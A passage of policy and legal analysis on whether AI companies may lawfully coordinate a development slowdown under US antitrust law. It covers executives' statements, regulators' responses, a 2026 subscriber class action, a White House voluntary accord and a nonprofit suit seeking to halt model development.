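In July 2026, senior people at several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Their position was similar to that of the February signers. Each company would find it easier to do the right thing if it knew that its rivals would do the same.

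On 12 September Amodei published his proposal for a joint slowdown. About an hour later Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now called SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, agreed the same day. Hassabis linked the idea to an industry-wide standards body he had proposed two months earlier. Altman committed OpenAI to only one part of the plan, the outside evaluators.

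Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. The next day, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that the three needed no waiver to talk about it, The Indian Express reported. Lehane did not mention SpaceXAI, so the group in talks seems to have been smaller than the group that had endorsed Amodei.

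The companies split in February over the Pentagon's classified work, which one company could take from another, but they could agree quickly in September because endorsing a slowdown required no sacrifice. In a prisoner's dilemma every player wants the others to cooperate, so a chief executive's praise for restraint is little evidence that he will practise it. Actual pauses are better evidence, and OpenAI and Anthropic both made some, but separately. On 30 November their leaders again called for tighter rules, also separately, each pointing to the company's own decisions to pause testing or release, according to Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*.

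### What competitors may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They forbid some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, without asking whether a particular one did harm. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

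Section 1 applies only to agreements. A company may slow its own development for any reason, including that a rival has slowed down, as long as the two have not agreed to do so.

Mondaq and the law firm Vinson & Elkins, whose view Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) summarises, draw similar lines through the kinds of cooperation that AI companies might want:

| Subject | Example | Legal risk |
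|---|---|---|
| Threats | One company warns the others of a new way around its safeguards | Low |
| Testing | Companies run safety tests on each other's models | Usually low |
| Standards | Companies agree which tests a model should pass before release | Depends on the details, such as whom the standard shuts out |
| Pace | Companies agree not to train a larger model before a set date | High |

A company that receives a warning about a threat still decides what to build, when to release it and what to charge, whereas a pact on the pace of development takes some of those decisions away. Vinson & Elkins thinks the rule of reason is a fragile defence for such a pact, because an agreement between rivals to produce less is close to the core of what antitrust law prohibits.

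A safety motive may not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, because the Sherman Act rests on the judgment that competition is good for the public, and an industry can't escape the Act by arguing otherwise. AI companies could reply that customers want safe models, so a joint delay improves the product. That argument is reasonable where customers would suffer the harm, but weaker for accidents like the July attack, where the victim, Hugging Face, had no part in the test.

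A joint refusal to sell to the Pentagon without use limits would raise a different question. In 1983, private lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., together stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The FTC brought a case against them, and in 1990 the Supreme Court held that they had broken antitrust law, although they argued that better pay would give their clients a better defence. The lawyers wanted more money for themselves, whereas AI companies that insisted on use limits would be giving up sales. Courts have protected some boycotts with purely political aims, so the companies might win, but they would be arguing against a government that was also their customer.

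### Permission short of a waiver

Companies that want reassurance can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge a planned collaboration. The department can also publish general guidance, such as its 2014 statement with the FTC on cyberattacks. In 2015 Congress exempted the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law. This offers some support for a narrow exemption, since Congress granted one for conduct that officials already regarded as mostly harmless.

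Agency guidance protects companies less than an exemption does. An agency can promise not to sue, but it can't stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing. Courts may still find the agency's view persuasive, according to Mondaq. An agency also can't create an exemption that Congress has not enacted. The FTC's 2025 statement on workers interpreted an existing exemption.

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, offers stronger protection. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The Attorney General must first find that a less restrictive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. An arrangement like this might suit supporters of supervised cooperation, but it depends on an administration that wants the companies to cooperate, and it would put the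 government, their biggest critic and would-be customer, in charge of the meetings.

Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks that AI companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He is probably right about testing and threats, but that room may not extend to a slowdown, which at least some companies wanted. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. That exemption would go well beyond the "narrow waiver" in Amodei's essay.

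### The officials' answers

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He compared the combination to digging a moat, because he thinks such companies want barriers against newcomers. He said he was giving his personal opinion and that the President would set AI policy.

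Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, reached a similar conclusion because she thinks existing law already covers dangerous AI products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, the Associate Attorney General, who was running the division by September, also thought existing law was sufficient. He mentioned the 2014 statement and promised a meeting to anyone at a frontier company who had a concern.

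Officials of both parties therefore gave the companies much the same answer, that they don't need an exemption. Such agreement is rare and gives the answer some weight. That answer allows a company to share threat data, but it amounts to a refusal when a company wants to agree with others on a slower pace of development.

Woodward's offer may also depend on who leads the division. Its previous head left in February and President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to the post in July, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Woodward became one of two leaders of a task force that the department announced on 5 November to coordinate enforcement on AI. A company that accepts his offer would therefore be explaining its plans to someone whose work includes finding misconduct by AI companies. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026)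 reports that the task force published guidance on 3 December, but it covers how prosecutors assess a company's compliance programme and does not help competitors work out what they may discuss.

Republican senator Josh Hawley told a congressional hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules for such an important technology under the protection of a waiver. Gomez has commercial interests of his own, since a slowdown among the leading companies would give Cohere time to catch up, but standards written by those companies could raise its costs. He evidently worries more about the standards.

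In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of views from antitrust experts across the political spectrum. Most contributors reject a formal antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance or prompt business reviews. One recalls a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another fears that once officials accept safety as an excuse for suppressing competition, they will have to consider many other social goals, and prefers guidance because it is easier to withdraw than a statute. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination, and another thinks the best policy is regulation before release, because the major developers have shown that they lack the right incentives.

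The contributor who wants regulation offers the most complete answer to the problem of pace. The others explain how companies can talk without breaking antitrust law, but a company afraid to slow down alone needs some assurance that its rivals will slow down too, which guidance that forbids companies to agree on pace can't provide.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paid subscribers across the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they make a single claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act and seek an injunction and three times their losses (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

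*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a suit whose plaintiffs argue that AI companies agreed in public to slow down. The plaintiffs have no secret emails, the evidence usually sought in cartel cases. Instead, they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite his remark about needing a waiver as proof that he understood the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They also allege that company representatives have met regularly in a working group since July. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself, lobby for regulation or ask for an exemption.

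The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement is uneven. Musk committed to nothing in his three words, and Altman promised that day only to admit evaluators, which doesn't limit anyone's output. But two days later Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and the plaintiffs can look for more evidence in the weeks of talks that Lehane described. If the talks covered only testing and threats, they were probably lawful.

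Showing a loss is harder because subscription prices did not rise. The plaintiffs instead claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that subscribers paid the same price for a product that was improving more slowly than it would have under competition. They concede that the effect had not yet reached the products on sale. A court would have to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the alleged pact, much as analysts of missile contracts had to guess what a single supplier would have charged.

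Antitrust damages rules can put pressure on defendants even when the case against them is weak. A losing defendant may have to pay the whole tripled sum, less whatever the others paid to settle, and can't recover a share from them. If 10 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, the loss would be $120 million, or $360 million when tripled. If the plaintiffs have a one-in-four chance of winning, and all four companies fight and would split the damages equally, each expects to pay $22.5 million. If one company settles for $10 million, the other three each expect to pay about $29 million, so two of them settle for $20 million each. The last company faces the remaining $310 million alone and expects to pay $77.5 million. The plaintiffs' expected total has risen from $90 million to about $128 million, although their case is no stronger.

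Defendants can sign agreements to share any judgment, which removes much of the pressure to settle early. Without such an agreement, each defendant has a reason to settle before the others, as Liggett did in the tobacco cases. Companies that settle often promise to help the plaintiffs with evidence against the remaining defendants.

SpaceXAI has already asked the court to separate it from the case and invoked arbitration, in which customers usually have to bring their claims privately and one at a time. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed this. The judge refused to let the company split off, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling did not decide whether the four companies had an unlawful agreement. The court had set a first case conference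 for 23 December.

### One accord with six companies

While the subscribers were suing over voluntary cooperation, the White House arranged a voluntary accord on AI. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, but it is the clearest case in 2026 of the American government dealing with the providers as a group, after the Pentagon had signed them up one at a time in the spring.

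The two approaches suit different aims. The Pentagon wanted each company to give up something that its rivals might also give up, so it gained by keeping each one unsure what the others would do. Companies accept outside auditors more readily when their rivals do too. But a voluntary accord among six signatories can't be stricter than the least willing one will accept. The mild terms may also reflect what the government wanted, since Trump had rejected calls for regulation about two weeks earlier.

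The signatories included all four defendants in *Buist*. The Spanish-language Legal 500 column calls this paradoxical, because the government brought the companies together to regulate themselves but gave them no guarantee or immunity in return. The accord probably adds little to their legal risk, though, because an auditor or a board committee doesn't by itself make any company release fewer models. The companies would be much more exposed if they used the same meetings to agree on a release schedule.

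### How enforcement keeps companies apart

Ferguson wants to protect newcomers from the leading companies, and the subscribers want better products for their money. Neither has any obvious interest in helping the Pentagon remove use limits. But a rule that stops rivals from agreeing on their terms also stops them from assuring each other that they will refuse a customer's terms, even when that customer is the Pentagon.

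The *Buist* lawsuit has made it even riskier for companies to give each other assurances. The plaintiffs cite one executive who said that companies would need permission and another who said that they would not wait for it, so a lawyer might well advise a third executive to say nothing. In the stag hunt, a company gives in if its rivals stay silent. The lawsuit could also make executives wary of explaining an ordinary pause, in case a plaintiff presents it as one side of a bargain. Recruits, customers and regulators learn a good deal from such explanations.

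Enforcement can also be selective. The Justice Department could approve joint testing in a business review but decline to address use limits, leaving the companies able to cooperate only where the government benefits. The department's 2019 inquiry into the carmakers that sided with California shows that this risk is real. A published rule about what companies may discuss would give officials less room to be selective than case-by-case letters.

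Competition law doesn't explain why the companies divided in February. OpenAI had a commercial reason to sign, and there is no evidence that its lawyers stopped it from joining Anthropic. The law mainly makes the division hard to repair, because the companies can't simply meet and agree on what they will all refuse.

AI companies can still keep to the same limits without an agreement if each can see what the others do. In the repeated version of the opening example, secrecy made it harder for two companies to keep refusing. Governments could therefore help companies restrain themselves lawfully by making contracts, test results and training plans more visible. This is easier for limits on use, which a government could publish, than for the pace of development, which outsiders can't observe without access to the company.

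A court or a legislature could also slow every company at once. On 12 November four nonprofit organisations, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in a California state court in San Francisco, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. They claim that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's property, including their computers, and they want a judge to stop all five from developing or releasing new models. Four of the five are also defending themselves in another San Francisco court against the charge that they agreed to slow down. A judge is unlikely to order anything so sweeping as a halt, but companies that obeyed such an order would be slowing down together without an agreement between them.
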